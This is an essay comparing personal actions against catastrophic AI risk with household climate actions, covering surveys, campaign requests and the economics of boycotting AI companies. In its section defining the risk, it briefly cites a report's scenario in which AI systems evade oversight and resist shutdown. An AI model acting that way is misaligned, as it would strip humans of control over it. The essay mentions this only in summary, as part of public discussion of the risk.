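# Personal actions against AI risk compared with climate change

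## What a personal action is, and the claim that AI risk has none

People who worry about climate change can do plenty in their own lives, such as eating less meat, flying less or sorting their rubbish. People who worry that advanced AI could kill or disempower humanity mostly hear that they should write to politicians, join a protest or tell their friends. A commenter on LessWrong, a web forum where people have long debated AI risk, wrote that in their experience most members of the public agree that extinction from AI is a big deal but then go about their day, because they have no power over it and no obvious way to help. On climate, the commenter said, people understand that they should recycle and not leave the water running, and some will give money to clean up the ocean if a popular YouTuber asks them to.

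The same commenter thinks that none of these familiar climate actions does much about climate change, and wants any AI equivalent to do more. This is fair to recycling but a little harsh on household actions in general. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, note that people favour low-impact actions such as recycling over high-impact ones such as flying less, so at least one action on the usual list does matter. The commenter's own suggestion for AI is to teach people that AI will take jobs, and so build support for a universal basic income. This asks people for political support but gives them nothing to do at home.

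### The risk and its producers

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Experts disagree about its size. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues. Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, states that humans could lose control if AI systems became able to evade oversight, execute long-term plans and resist shutdown, and that expert views on the likelihood vary widely. Legislators use "catastrophic" for much smaller events. California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law, applies it to incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* explains.

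The California law is clearer about who produces the risk. It regulates "frontier developers", the few companies that train the most capable models, and sets the threshold at models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples of firms the law covers. With climate change, ordinary cars and boilers emit greenhouse gases, so a person who drives less emits less. Individuals don't train frontier models, so whatever a customer does about catastrophic AI risk has to work through a company, which may not respond. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a dissenting post on the fast.ai website, argues that the industry leaders who signed a public statement on extinction risk were themselves the people best placed to act on it.

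### Household, civic and self-protective actions

A household action is something a person does at home or as a consumer to reduce a hazard directly. Eating less meat is the standard climate example. The nearest AI example is giving up a chatbot in the belief that less demand will slow the development of dangerous systems. *Theory of Environmentally Significant Behavior*, an environmental psychology paper, similarly distinguishes the "private sphere", where people buy, use and throw away household products, from public-sphere behaviour such as activism.

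This definition depends on an action's purpose, whether or not the action succeeds. Recycling for the sake of the climate is a household action even if it achieves little, and so is giving up a chatbot for the sake of human survival. Taken literally, then, the claim that AI risk has no household action is false. But hardly anyone may have heard of such an action, or the available one may not work. Better publicity would make the action more widely known, but it would not help if the action leaves the developers' plans unchanged.

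A civic action is something a person does to change what governments or companies do. Examples include voting for a candidate who promises a carbon tax and standing outside an AI company's office with a placard. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people did the latter at Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026. A boycott, an organised refusal to buy from a company in order to change its conduct, is also a civic action because of its aim, although it feels like a household action to the person cancelling a subscription. Cancelling an AI subscription can be either kind of action, which makes AI products an interesting test case.

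A self-protective action shields one's own household from a hazard without reducing the hazard itself. Preparing a house for a hurricane or learning to cope with a heatwave protects people from weather that climate change can make worse. The usual AI example is retraining for a job that software is less likely to take, but that protects against unemployment rather than catastrophe. It is hard to think of anything a household could buy to protect itself from human extinction.

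### Being able to act, and expecting it to work

Psychologists distinguish two beliefs about an action. Self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry it out, and response efficacy is the belief that it would reduce the danger. A smoker with a bad cough may find it very easy to take a spoonful of honey but doubt that it will help, which is high self-efficacy and low response efficacy. The same smoker may be certain that giving up cigarettes would help but doubt that they can manage it, which is low self-efficacy and high response efficacy.

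Bostrom, Hayes and Crosman (2018), in *Efficacy, Action and Support for Reducing Climate Change Risks*, turned the two beliefs into survey questions. They asked two groups of Americans, 405 online workers and a national panel of 1,820, to rate how easy or hard it would be for someone to change their behaviour in a specific way (on a seven-point scale) and what effect the change would have on global warming (on a five-point scale). Respondents distinguished between the two beliefs, and also between their own actions and those of governments and groups. A person can therefore believe that government action would work, that their own would not, and that both are feasible. These findings are about climate change, and only the way of asking the question carries over to AI.

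The distinction between believing you can act and believing the action would work also applies to civic action. *What motivates people to defend science*, a study of the 2017 March for Science, cites earlier climate research in which both beliefs led to intentions to sign petitions, contact officials and attend rallies. Most people could write to a legislator about AI in about twenty minutes, but they may not think the letter would change anything.

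In these terms, the LessWrong comment contains two complaints. The first, that people "have no power", is about response efficacy. The second, that there is no obvious action, is more basic, because a person with no action in mind has nothing to judge as easy or hard, useful or useless. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, tries to answer both. Its article *The difficult psychology of existential risk* ends by naming some actions (write a letter, go to a protest, donate, join a community) and assures the reader that they are not that hard and have a real impact. Readers can check the difficulty against their own schedules, but they mostly have to take the impact on trust.

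### Two claims about the gap

There are two opposing claims about how the lack of a familiar household action affects people who worry about AI. The disengagement claim is that these people disengage, meaning that their attention, concern and action all fade, because they cannot turn worry into a routine. The politics claim is that they turn to politics because no easier action is available.

Many campaigners make the disengagement claim. PauseAI also observes that most people who learn about extinction risks carry on as if they had learned nothing, and describes the powerlessness of those who do take the risk seriously. Transformer says "most of us can't do anything at all" to change the course of AI, and quotes John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, as saying that the task is to persuade people they can make a difference. In the discussion of *Raising the voices that actually count*,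 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the poster says effective altruism, the charity movement behind much early work on AI safety, needs to give outsiders channels for action. The claim also has some theoretical support, since psychologists who study fear appeals expect a frightening message to move people only when it comes with an action they believe in.

This evidence is thin. It consists of impressions from people in or close to the movement, who mostly meet the public when trying to recruit it. They also complain of having nothing to do at all, which is broader than having nothing to do at home, and the remedies they propose are largely civic. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk, supports the first half of the LessWrong comment, that people agree verbally. Of those who answered afterwards, 96% agreed that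 existential risk from AI should be a global priority. But these people had chosen to attend, and their median estimate of the risk from AI developed unimpeded was already 50% before the talk. The figures measure belief and don't show what people did afterwards.

Going about one's day is also weak evidence of disengagement, because someone who still cares about the risk may choose to live the same way. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that normal life is worth living even under a real threat. He compares the situation to the Cold War, when a small but real risk of nuclear war gave most people no reason to change their lives radically unless their actions affected that risk.

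The politics claim starts from a worry about climate campaigns. If household actions satisfy the urge to do something, they may use up energy that would otherwise go into politics. Sinclair and colleagues, who trace the carbon footprint measure to the oil company British Petroleum, mention a similar argument that too much attention to one's own footprint can make changes to the whole system seem less urgent. If this is right, people worried about AI have no household actions to distract them, so they turn to politics instead, for example by writing to their representative.

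Some people who have no easy private action against AI risk do turn to politics, but *Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that people don't naturally end up there. It describes people drawn to PauseAI's American branch who grow frustrated with protests, which start small and need a lot of cooperation. They would rather make a post or video that goes viral, which they can do alone in days or weeks. People who lack an easy private action may therefore invent one. The lack of such actions also hasn't yet produced many voters who care about AI risk. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, PauseAI's case for its own funding, a member of the European Parliament tells the campaigners that she agrees with them but cannot act without public support.

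Frustration can also lead to violence. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in April 2026, Transformer argued that political organising gives people a more structured outlet than violence does. On that view, political action needs organisers and won't arise just because people lack alternatives.

### Other reasons for low engagement

Both claims assume that the lack of a household action matters, but it may not. People may pay little attention to catastrophic AI risk because they have barely heard of it, do not believe in it, or care more about other things.

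The best evidence for this concerns AI directly. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Around 60% said they were concerned about losing control of AI, in line with other polls, but respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Wide concern combined with low priority would produce the behaviour the LessWrong commenter saw, even if the availability of household actions made no difference. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, also interprets the polls as showing much less public concern about AI risk than about nuclear weapons or the climate.

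Trippenbach and colleagues then tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to learn which would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. Respondents repeatedly picked the most and least compelling message from sets of four. Of the six themes, messages about jobs and children did best and messages about extinction did worst. The researchers attribute this to people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth and the remoteness of the danger from their own lives. The researchers work for campaigning and policy organisations. Their method also forces a ranking, so a message in last place could still move some people to act.

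They do not pursue another reading, which is that jobs and children are also themes on which people can take personal action. A worker can retrain, and a parent can keep a child away from a chatbot. So the message test cannot rule out the disengagement claim. The focus groups offer a small hint in favour of the politics claim. Participants who cared deeply about their jobs rarely connected the threat with political action, and often thought it was their own responsibility to retrain. Retraining seems to have taken the place of political action for them, though this comes from only a few group discussions, which were about employment and not extinction.

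Disagreement about priorities is also one of the causes. The fast.ai post questions why extinction from AI should come ahead of a pandemic, a war that has made nuclear conflict an imminent threat, and a climate catastrophe that has very likely already begun. Someone persuaded by that argument would not be held back by a lack of things to do. Climate change has also had a long head start. The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, points to more than forty years of institution-building on climate, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the Paris Agreement, compared with a handful of underfunded AI safety institutes. Comparing the public response to the two risks without accounting for this history would credit recycling with whatever those decades achieved.

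### What would count as evidence

The disengagement claim and the politics claim can both be true of different people. Someone mildly worried about AI may look for an easy thing to do, find none and lose interest, while someone very worried may look for a protest to join. The result would be a small movement made up almost entirely of activists. But such a movement would also be likely if most people had never thought much about AI risk, so its existence does not establish either claim.

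A better test would give people who are equally worried about AI the same account of the risk and the same invitation to write to a legislator, and give half of them a household action as well. If the disengagement claim is right, that half should still be paying more attention and doing more some weeks later. If the politics claim is right, fewer of them should write the letter. Both could happen at once, so the test should measure attention and letters separately. A single score for "engagement" could hide a fall in letters behind a rise in attention. If the two halves behave alike, the lack of a household action is probably not the problem, or at least the action offered does not solve it.

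Surveys can give weaker evidence. The results would support the disengagement claim if, among people who give AI the same priority, those who know of a household action they believe in stay more engaged. They would support the politics claim if those who know of none do more civic work. But caring about a subject leads people to look for things to do about it, so engagement may be the cause of knowing about an action rather than the effect. Climate experiments avoid that problem by assigning the action at random, but every household contributes to climate change, and a person who believes that driving less helps may not believe that cancelling a chatbot does.

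## What climate and AI campaigns ask people to do

People can look up how much driving less helps the climate. Wynes and Nicholas (2017), in *The climate mitigation gap*, used 148 scenarios from 39 sources to estimate how much one person in a developed country reduces greenhouse gas emissions by changing one habit. Living without a car saves an average of 2.4 tonnes a year, skipping one return flight across the Atlantic saves 1.6 tonnes, and a year without meat saves 0.8 tonnes. These are tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which counts other gases, such as methane, as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.

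Most familiar household actions save much less. Recycling everything for a year saves about 0.21 tonnes, as does hanging clothes out to dry. Washing clothes in cold water saves 0.25 tonnes, insulating walls 0.18 and changing light bulbs about 0.1. The saving from buying renewable electricity is harder to estimate. It can be up to 2.5 tonnes where a lot of fossil fuel is burned for power, but it is almost nothing in Britain, where double-counting of green power is a problem.

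The average American emits about 16 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Wynes and Nicholas cite a target of 2.1 tonnes per person by 2050 to keep warming below 2°C. By their figures, a meat-eater who takes one transatlantic return flight a year exceeds that target, even without counting heating or driving.

"The Climate Mitigation Gap" estimates that having one fewer child saves 58.6 tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year, which is its largest figure and its least certain. The estimate is this high only because the method assigns each parent half of the child's emissions, a quarter of each grandchild's, and so on down the generations. It also assumes that these descendants will emit at historical rates, so the saving shrinks if the economy gets much cleaner.

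The other figures have limits too. They are for people who make the change completely, and they leave out rebound effects, such as spending the money saved on petrol on a holiday abroad. Wynes and Nicholas call them best estimates, most useful for comparing actions whose effects differ greatly. Giving up a car, for example, cuts emissions by about eleven times as much as recycling, while the difference between recycling and cold washing means very little.

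Other researchers rank the actions in a similar order. *19 Ways to Help the Climate, Ranked*, by the World Resources Institute (WRI), an environmental research organisation, puts living car-free first by a wide margin. It rates going vegan as nearly three times as effective as wasting less food and 30 times as effective as composting. Elsewhere, WRI estimates that a vegan diet saves nearly a ton a year, that eating less meat saves 40% as much, and that living car-free saves 78 times as much as composting. These figures imply that giving up a car saves roughly two and a half tonnes a year, close to Wynes and Nicholas's average. Ivanova et al. (2020) found median savings of more than 1.7 tonnes for living car-free, for switching to an electric car and for taking one fewer long return flight, and 0.8 tonnes for a vegan diet.

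WRI's working paper *The Effective Impact of Behavioral Shifts in Energy, Transport, and Food* estimates that a full set of changes in these areas could save 6.53 tonnes a year, slightly more than the average person on Earth emits. Programmes that try to change individuals without changing anything around them achieve only about a tenth of that, mostly because few people change. These programmes covered more than 1.3 million people and typically improved the target behaviour by ten percentage points compared with a control group. The reduction to a tenth therefore doesn't apply to someone who does sell their car. WRI attributes the shortfall to a lack of buses, chargers and subsidies.

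### The actions people believe in

The public ranks these actions quite differently. *What difference can I make in the climate crisis?* (Jack-Scott, 2024) reports a 2021 Ipsos poll in which nearly 60% of people named recycling as the best way to cut emissions in rich countries. Buying renewable energy or avoiding one long-distance flight saves about eight times as much as recycling. Very few respondents realised that diet made a significant difference. Jack-Scott does not give the wording of the question, and the 60% would be less striking if people could pick several answers. But WRI describes the same pattern, with people overestimating easy changes such as recycling and underestimating the effect of flying less and eating less meat.

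Wynes and Nicholas went through ten Canadian science textbooks and found 216 recommendations for individuals. Only eight (4%) were for the four actions they consider most effective: having fewer children, living car-free, not flying and eating a plant-based diet. Seven of the ten books recommended recycling. One suggested reusable shopping bags as an example of how making a difference doesn't have to be difficult. The bags save 5 kilograms of carbon dioxide a year, less than 1% of what a year without meat saves.

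Wynes and Nicholas found a similar slant in official guides from Australia, Canada, the European Union and the United States. All four recommended recycling and saving water, and none recommended a plant-based diet, although the European guide suggested eating less meat. The only civic actions they found in the guides were spreading awareness and trying to influence an employer or a school. The textbooks had slightly more on politics, with some mentions of voting, petitions and letters to officials.

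The LessWrong commenter described the official advice quite accurately when they gave recycling and turning off the tap as examples of what people know to do about climate change. An action can become universal and make people feel that they are helping without doing much about the hazard, which matters for anyone who wants an equivalent for AI.

### BP and the carbon footprint

A carbon footprint is the total emissions from a person's way of life. WRI, like Sinclair and colleagues, traces the personal footprint to the oil company BP, which launched a calculator in 2004 to persuade people to measure their own.

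WRI claims that BP's campaign succeeded in shifting people's attention from fossil fuel companies to their own habits. BP had an obvious interest in that shift, but WRI gives no measurements of where people placed the blame before and after 2004, so it is less clear how much the campaign changed. WRI also found that providing information, including through carbon calculators, is one of the weakest ways to change behaviour, so BP's calculator may have done little to shrink people's footprints.

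The reply to the charge is that household demand does drive emissions. Drivers burn the petrol BP sells, and BP would sell less if they drove less. Wynes and Nicholas describe the build-up of greenhouse gases as the sum of billions of individual decisions, and cite an estimate that high-carbon individuals produce nearly half of all emissions. WRI accepts much of this. It points out that bike lanes need cyclists, and cites an estimate by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that comprehensive changes in behaviour, with supporting policies and technology, could cut global emissions by up to 70% by 2050.

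The carbon footprint may be a reasonable measure of the emissions a person's consumption causes, even if BP promoted it for selfish reasons. A more practical complaint is that people who count their own carbon may stop there. WRI responds by asking readers to choose the most effective household changes they can afford and also to vote, sign petitions and join campaigns, which it ranks among the most effective things a person can do. It cites Greenpeace's campaign against Nestlé over palm oil from cleared Indonesian forests, after which Nestlé dropped the supplier.

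### The AI campaigns' requests

AI campaigns ask for a much narrower set of actions. As of April 2026, PauseAI's list, *Take action*, starts with joining PauseAI and its chat server. It then lists donating, emailing a politician ("emails are completely overpowered"), protesting, lobbying, talking to people, handing out flyers, posting on social media and signing petitions. PauseAI says the most important thing persuasive readers can do is convince one person in their government to work towards a global pause.

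PauseAI has also drafted a redesign, *Get Involved*, which was on a preview site in April 2026 and sorts the actions by how much time people have. Someone with five minutes can sign petitions. Someone with an hour can talk to a friend or write to a representative, though PauseAI says writing takes only a few minutes. With a few hours, people can phone legislators' offices, and with a day they can go to a protest or organise one. People who want to go "all in" can set up a local chapter or apply for a paid job.

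ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), works even harder to make political action quick. In *How You Can Help*, it offers tools to email, write to or call elected representatives, which it says takes one to three minutes. People who can spare five minutes a week can sign up for MicroCommit, which gives them one small task at a time. British supporters can use a ControlAI form that generates an email to their member of parliament in less than a minute. In *How to Help*, as of May 2026, ControlAI said the main action for an individual citizen was to contact their senators through its automated form. It also supplied the material for 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a September 2026 phone script for Americans to ask members of Congress to back a bill requiring AI companies to keep the means to shut down their models.

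The Center for AI Safety asks for less. Its form, *Reach Your Officials About AI*, finds a person's representatives, drafts a message on the issues they choose and sends it. The only other request is to share the form. The organisation calls this an easy two-step process in *Take Action on AI* but doesn't say how long it takes. It advertises its *Career Opportunities* separately. In December 2024, *Take Action* on the website of its AI safety textbook meant subscribing to newsletters, taking a course or finding work in the field.

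In *Take Action*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to be able to shut down dangerous AI projects, mainly asks people to talk to others about the risk and learn more about it themselves. It also lists places to donate and work.

The table sorts these requests into household, civic, self-protective, persuasion, donation and career actions. Persuasion here means trying to change the minds of people outside government, such as friends or journalists. Reading about AI and joining a chat server don't fit any of these categories, so the table lists them as preparation. The climate figures are Wynes and Nicholas's averages for developed countries.

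| Issue | Request | Kind | Source | Saving or time given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | Live without a car | Household | Wynes and Nicholas | 2.4 tonnes a year |
| Climate | Skip one transatlantic return flight | Household | Wynes and Nicholas | 1.6 tonnes |
| Climate | Stop eating meat | Household | Wynes and Nicholas | 0.8 tonnes a year |
| Climate | Recycle everything | Household | Wynes and Nicholas | 0.21 tonnes a year |
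| Climate | Insulate the walls | Household | Wynes and Nicholas | 0.18 tonnes a year |
| Climate | Vote, sign petitions, join campaigns | Civic | WRI | None |
| AI | Email or write to a legislator | Civic | ControlAI, PauseAI, Center for AI Safety | From under 1 minute to "a few minutes" |
| AI | Sign petitions | Civic | PauseAI, ControlAI | Within 5 minutes |
| AI | Phone legislators' offices | Civic | PauseAI, ControlAI | 1 to 3 minutes (ControlAI); a few hours (PauseAI) |
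| AI | Join or organise a protest | Civic | PauseAI | A day |
| AI | Ask an employer to take a position | Civic | PauseAI | None |
| AI | Volunteer or start a local group | Civic | PauseAI | Several days or more |
| AI | Do a weekly MicroCommit task | Depends on the task | ControlAI, PauseAI | 5 minutes a week |
| AI | Talk to friends, family and colleagues | Persuasion | PauseAI, ControlAI, MIRI | Within an hour (PauseAI) |
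| AI | Share posts about AI risk | Persuasion | PauseAI, ControlAI | Within an hour (PauseAI) |
| AI | Hand out flyers, make videos or articles | Persuasion | PauseAI | None |
| AI | Approach journalists, influencers or film-makers | Persuasion | PauseAI, ControlAI | None |
| AI | Donate or buy merchandise | Donation | PauseAI, MIRI | None |
| AI | Refuse to work for AI companies | Career | PauseAI | None |
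| AI | Work on AI safety or for a campaign | Career | PauseAI, Center for AI Safety, MIRI | None |
| AI | Read, take a course, join a chat server | Preparation | PauseAI, ControlAI, Center for AI Safety | From 5 minutes to several days |

PauseAI also asks lawyers to help draft policy, professors to put resolutions on AI risk to their faculty senates, and politicians to summon the heads of AI companies to hearings. It asks newcomers to technical safety research to consider switching to advocacy, arguing that there isn't enough time for most of them to contribute otherwise.

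None of the AI campaigns asks people to change how they run their households or to take steps to protect themselves. The closest request to a consumer choice is to buy PauseAI's merchandise, which raises money for the campaign.

The last column also shows that people can compare household climate actions by their effect, but AI actions mostly by how long they take. ControlAI says that every call, email and letter makes "a massive difference", but nobody has estimated how much one email reduces the chance of catastrophe, and it is hard to see how anyone could. WRI doesn't give a number of tonnes for a vote either, so this is partly a difference between household and civic action in general.

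Even people who are highly concerned about climate change may not do what campaigns ask. Jack-Scott describes a survey by Carl Latkin and colleagues of Americans with this level of concern. Only 12% reported contacting elected officials and 32% reported signing petitions, although 69% said they voted for candidates who supported climate measures. The most common reason for not getting involved, cited by 57%, was feeling undertrained and thinking someone else could do it better, and half said nobody had asked them.

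These findings are about climate activism, but if people worried about AI are similar, a form that asks them to write and then drafts the letter should help with both problems. However, a one-minute form may also produce letters that legislators ignore. PauseAI's leaders disagree, arguing in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* that representatives pay less attention to how well people write than to how many write and how much they seem to care. This fits the campaigns' preference for very quick forms, though a message that takes less than a minute is weak evidence that the sender cares.

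### Giving up AI products

Climate groups ask people to use less of the thing that causes the harm. Asking people to stop using chatbots would be the AI equivalent, and this request is absent from PauseAI's two lists, the Center for AI Safety's form and MIRI's list. Under the heading "Personal Action", ControlAI's guide, *Ways to take action*, lists making a public commitment to advocacy, contacting film-makers and journalists, and staying informed.

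A campaign could still make the request elsewhere, such as in a newsletter or at a protest. Cancelling a subscription could also be one of MicroCommit's weekly tasks, which change and which PauseAI describes only as "bite-sized actions".

PauseAI asks workers, rather than customers, to withhold something. It tells people in the field not to work for AI companies and not to spread ideas for making AI faster or smarter. This is the closest item on its lists to giving up a car, because a researcher who refuses to build a dangerous system directly removes some of the labour it needs. PauseAI says in its *FAQ* that advanced AI requires "hordes of engineers with million-dollar paychecks", but few people who are worried about AI are in a position to refuse such a job.

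None of the groups explains on these lists why it leaves out non-use, but PauseAI's other writing suggests some reasons. In its FAQ, PauseAI says that it wants to stop only the development of the largest general-purpose systems, and that almost all existing AI would stay legal. It also says that current models are not an existential threat and that most of the next ones probably won't be either. That answer was still online in April 2026, although the question above it is about GPT-4, a model from 2023. An organisation with this view would have some trouble telling people that the chatbots they use are the problem. PauseAI also says that many of its members are technology enthusiasts and that some work in AI development.

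PauseAI also believes that only governments can stop the race between AI companies. On that view, persuading customers to leave one company would do little to slow the others.

Its leaders also want the movement to make one clear demand, a pause, and they worry that general anti-AI sentiment could pull it away from catastrophic risk. Asking everyone to give up AI might attract people with that sentiment. This might explain why the request is missing, but that is a guess, because the leaders don't make this argument about non-use themselves.

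MIRI warns supporters more generally against reasoning that something must be done, this is something, and therefore this must be done. That warning would apply to a token boycott. Recycling to help the climate is a fair example of the problem, since people overrate it so badly. Whether giving up a chatbot would be any better depends largely on whether customers' money and data today help build the more dangerous models that PauseAI expects later.

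## Whether one customer's refusal can reduce AI risk

Each tonne of carbon dioxide adds roughly as much warming as the one before. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2021 report gives a best estimate of 0.45°C per trillion tonnes, so the 2.4 tonnes a person saves by living without a car for a year prevent about a trillionth of a degree of warming. This is tiny, but a thousand people who do the same prevent a thousand times as much, without needing an oil company's agreement.

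Cancelling a chatbot subscription takes more steps to reduce risk. The company has to lose revenue, the loss has to make it spend less on its most advanced models, and the lower spending has to make a catastrophe less likely. Each step can fail. The company might cover the loss with investors' money, or cut its marketing and leave its research alone. If it does slow down, a less careful rival may overtake it.

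Some household climate actions don't cut emissions in exact proportion either, because their effect depends on how companies and other people respond. When one passenger stays at home, the airline still flies with an empty seat, and emissions fall only if weak demand eventually leads it to run fewer flights. Driving less can make petrol slightly cheaper and encourage someone else to drive more.

### One customer's share

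OpenAI had about $50 billion in annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at the end of November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). A ChatGPT subscription at $20 a month costs $240 a year, or about 5 billionths of that revenue. An earlier press figure of about $70 billion would make the share about 3 billionths, but Blake's *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (2026) reports that the figure has since come down to $50 billion, partly because of different accounting.

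One person's share of world emissions is even smaller. With about eight billion people, the average share is an eighth of a billionth. By the World Resources Institute's figures, the average person emits a little under 6.5 tonnes a year, so the world emits roughly 50 billion tonnes. An American who emits 16 tonnes accounts for about a third of a billionth of the total, and giving up a car removes about a twentieth of a billionth.

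The subscription is therefore about a hundred times as large a share of OpenAI's revenue as the car is of world emissions. This comparison makes the boycott look more effective than it is, because OpenAI is only one company. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at about $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate. The subscription is about 2 billionths of the two companies' combined annual revenue, which is still about forty times the car's share of emissions. The combined figure is rough because Anthropic counts the full value of its sales through cloud providers, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

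If giving up a subscription doesn't matter because one subscription is only a few billionths of the total, then giving up a car doesn't matter either. Any difference between the two cases comes from what happens after the customer acts.

### From a fee to a more dangerous model

Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, gives some idea of where customers' money goes. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion, or 55% of that revenue, on computing power and infrastructure, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). A year earlier, it spent about $2 on these for every dollar of revenue. Sacra, a research company, puts third-quarter spending on them at $9.86 billion, or 58% of revenue.

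These sums cover both training new models and running existing ones for customers, but not researchers' salaries. Half is therefore only a convenient guess at the share of revenue spent on frontier development. It is also an average, but someone about to cancel needs to know what the company would do differently with $240 less.

One customer's refusal probably does nothing to reduce AI risk in the short run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, as much as 546 million people would pay in a year at $240 each. He reads the filing as saying that the company's core plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If he is right, Anthropic would probably respond to lost revenue by cutting other spending before frontier research.

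Revenue matters more over several years. The Indian Express cites a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion in agreements by Anthropic for computing power, chips and data centres over the next decade. Anthropic can't pay that out of savings, so it needs many future customers, or investors who expect it to have them.

The last link, from spending to risk, is the hardest to measure, and nobody has a figure for it comparable to degrees of warming per trillion tonnes of emissions. Suppose, generously, that OpenAI's progress were exactly proportional to its revenue. Losing 5 billionths of a year's revenue would then set it back by 5 billionths of a year, or about 0.15 seconds. A million lost subscribers would set it back by a little under two days. Two more days might help safety researchers slightly, or might make no difference because another company was ahead anyway.

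### When customers switch to a rival

Someone who leaves ChatGPT may still want a chatbot, and may simply subscribe to another one. Economists call the share of lost custom that goes to rivals "diversion". The net effect of a boycott on risk is then:

E = r × (kA × hA − d × kB × hB)

Here r is the revenue that customers withdraw from the boycotted company, A. kA is the share of extra revenue that A spends on frontier development, and hA is the risk each of those dollars adds. d is diversion, and kB and hB are the same quantities as kA and hA for the rival, B. If E is positive, the boycott reduces risk.

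Suppose two similar companies, A and B, each put half of any extra revenue into frontier development. If a customer withdraws $240 from A, A spends $120 less on frontier development. If 80% of the withdrawn money goes to B, B gains $192 and spends $96 more. Frontier spending across the two companies then falls by only $24, a fifth of the cut at A.

The table gives E as a percentage of the effect the boycott would have if nobody switched. "Rival's risk" means the risk B adds per dollar of revenue (kB × hB), relative to A's. All values are illustrative.

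| What customers do | Diversion (d) | Rival's risk | Net effect (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop paying for AI altogether | 0 | Any | 100% |
| Mostly move to a less risky company | 0.8 | 0.5 | 60% |
| Mostly move to a similar company | 0.8 | 1 | 20% |
| All move to a similar company | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Mostly move to a riskier company | 0.8 | 1.5 | −20% |

E is zero when diversion equals A's risk per dollar of revenue divided by B's. If B is one and a half times as risky per dollar as A, the boycott has no net effect on risk at a diversion of two thirds and increases risk above that. A customer might also think that the good from A's safety work outweighs the harm from its models. If so, hA is negative, and taking revenue from A increases risk even if nobody switches to B.

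People who boycott one AI company are betting that its rivals are no worse, which is hard for customers to judge. Those who boycott all AI products avoid this problem, but if weaker demand leads companies to cut prices, other people who wouldn't have subscribed may do so.

People who can't do without AI at work can run an openly published model on their own computer, which sends no subscription fee to a frontier developer, or put off paying for as long as possible. One argument for waiting assumes that a company needs four generations of products to become hugely successful and that early customers matter as much as late ones. On those assumptions, someone who starts paying only at the fourth generation withholds three quarters of their support and still gets the best product. Waiting was probably a better plan a few years ago. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what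 it costs to build* (2026) reports that Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the spring of 2026.

### Free users, businesses and investors

Most people who use ChatGPT don't pay for it. OpenAI told investors that it had about 100 million paying customers, 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The other nearly 1.1 billion pay nothing. OpenAI also sells advertising, which in August was on track to bring in $1 billion a year, according to the Russian-language report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). That is a little under a dollar a year for each non-paying user.

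OpenAI also pays for the computing power those people use. If a free user brings in $1 a year from advertising and costs $5 to serve, OpenAI is $4 a year better off when they leave. This makes r negative in the formula, and the boycott gives the company slightly more to spend on frontier models. The $5 figure is invented, but the same can happen with subscribers who use far more than their fee covers.

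A free user who quits probably hurts OpenAI in the long run, though less than a subscriber who quits. Free users may start paying later, and their conversations may be useful for training. Using the free version heavily to raise OpenAI's costs could backfire as a protest, because the company could present that use to investors as demand.

Businesses provided more than half of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Blake reports, so the company would keep most of its revenue even if every household cancelled. At Anthropic, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over a year, The Indian Express reports, and Hindustan Times mentions about 250 that spend $10 million or more. One customer spending $100,000 is worth more than 400 subscriptions at $240, and one spending $10 million is worth more than 41,000.

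An employee who persuades their company to drop a large AI contract could withdraw far more revenue than they could by cancelling a subscription at home. This would be civic action, and much harder, because the employer would have to give up whatever the software was doing for it.

Investors fund much of OpenAI's spending. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI had third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent nearly $21 billion and its customers covered less than half. A boycott has less effect if investors replace the money customers withhold, but it could have more effect because investors consider revenue when they value a company. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about $25 for each dollar of annual revenue. If that ratio held, losing a subscriber who pays $240 a year would lower the valuation by $6,000.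 If the company then sold 2% of its shares, it would raise $120 less, in addition to losing the $240 fee.

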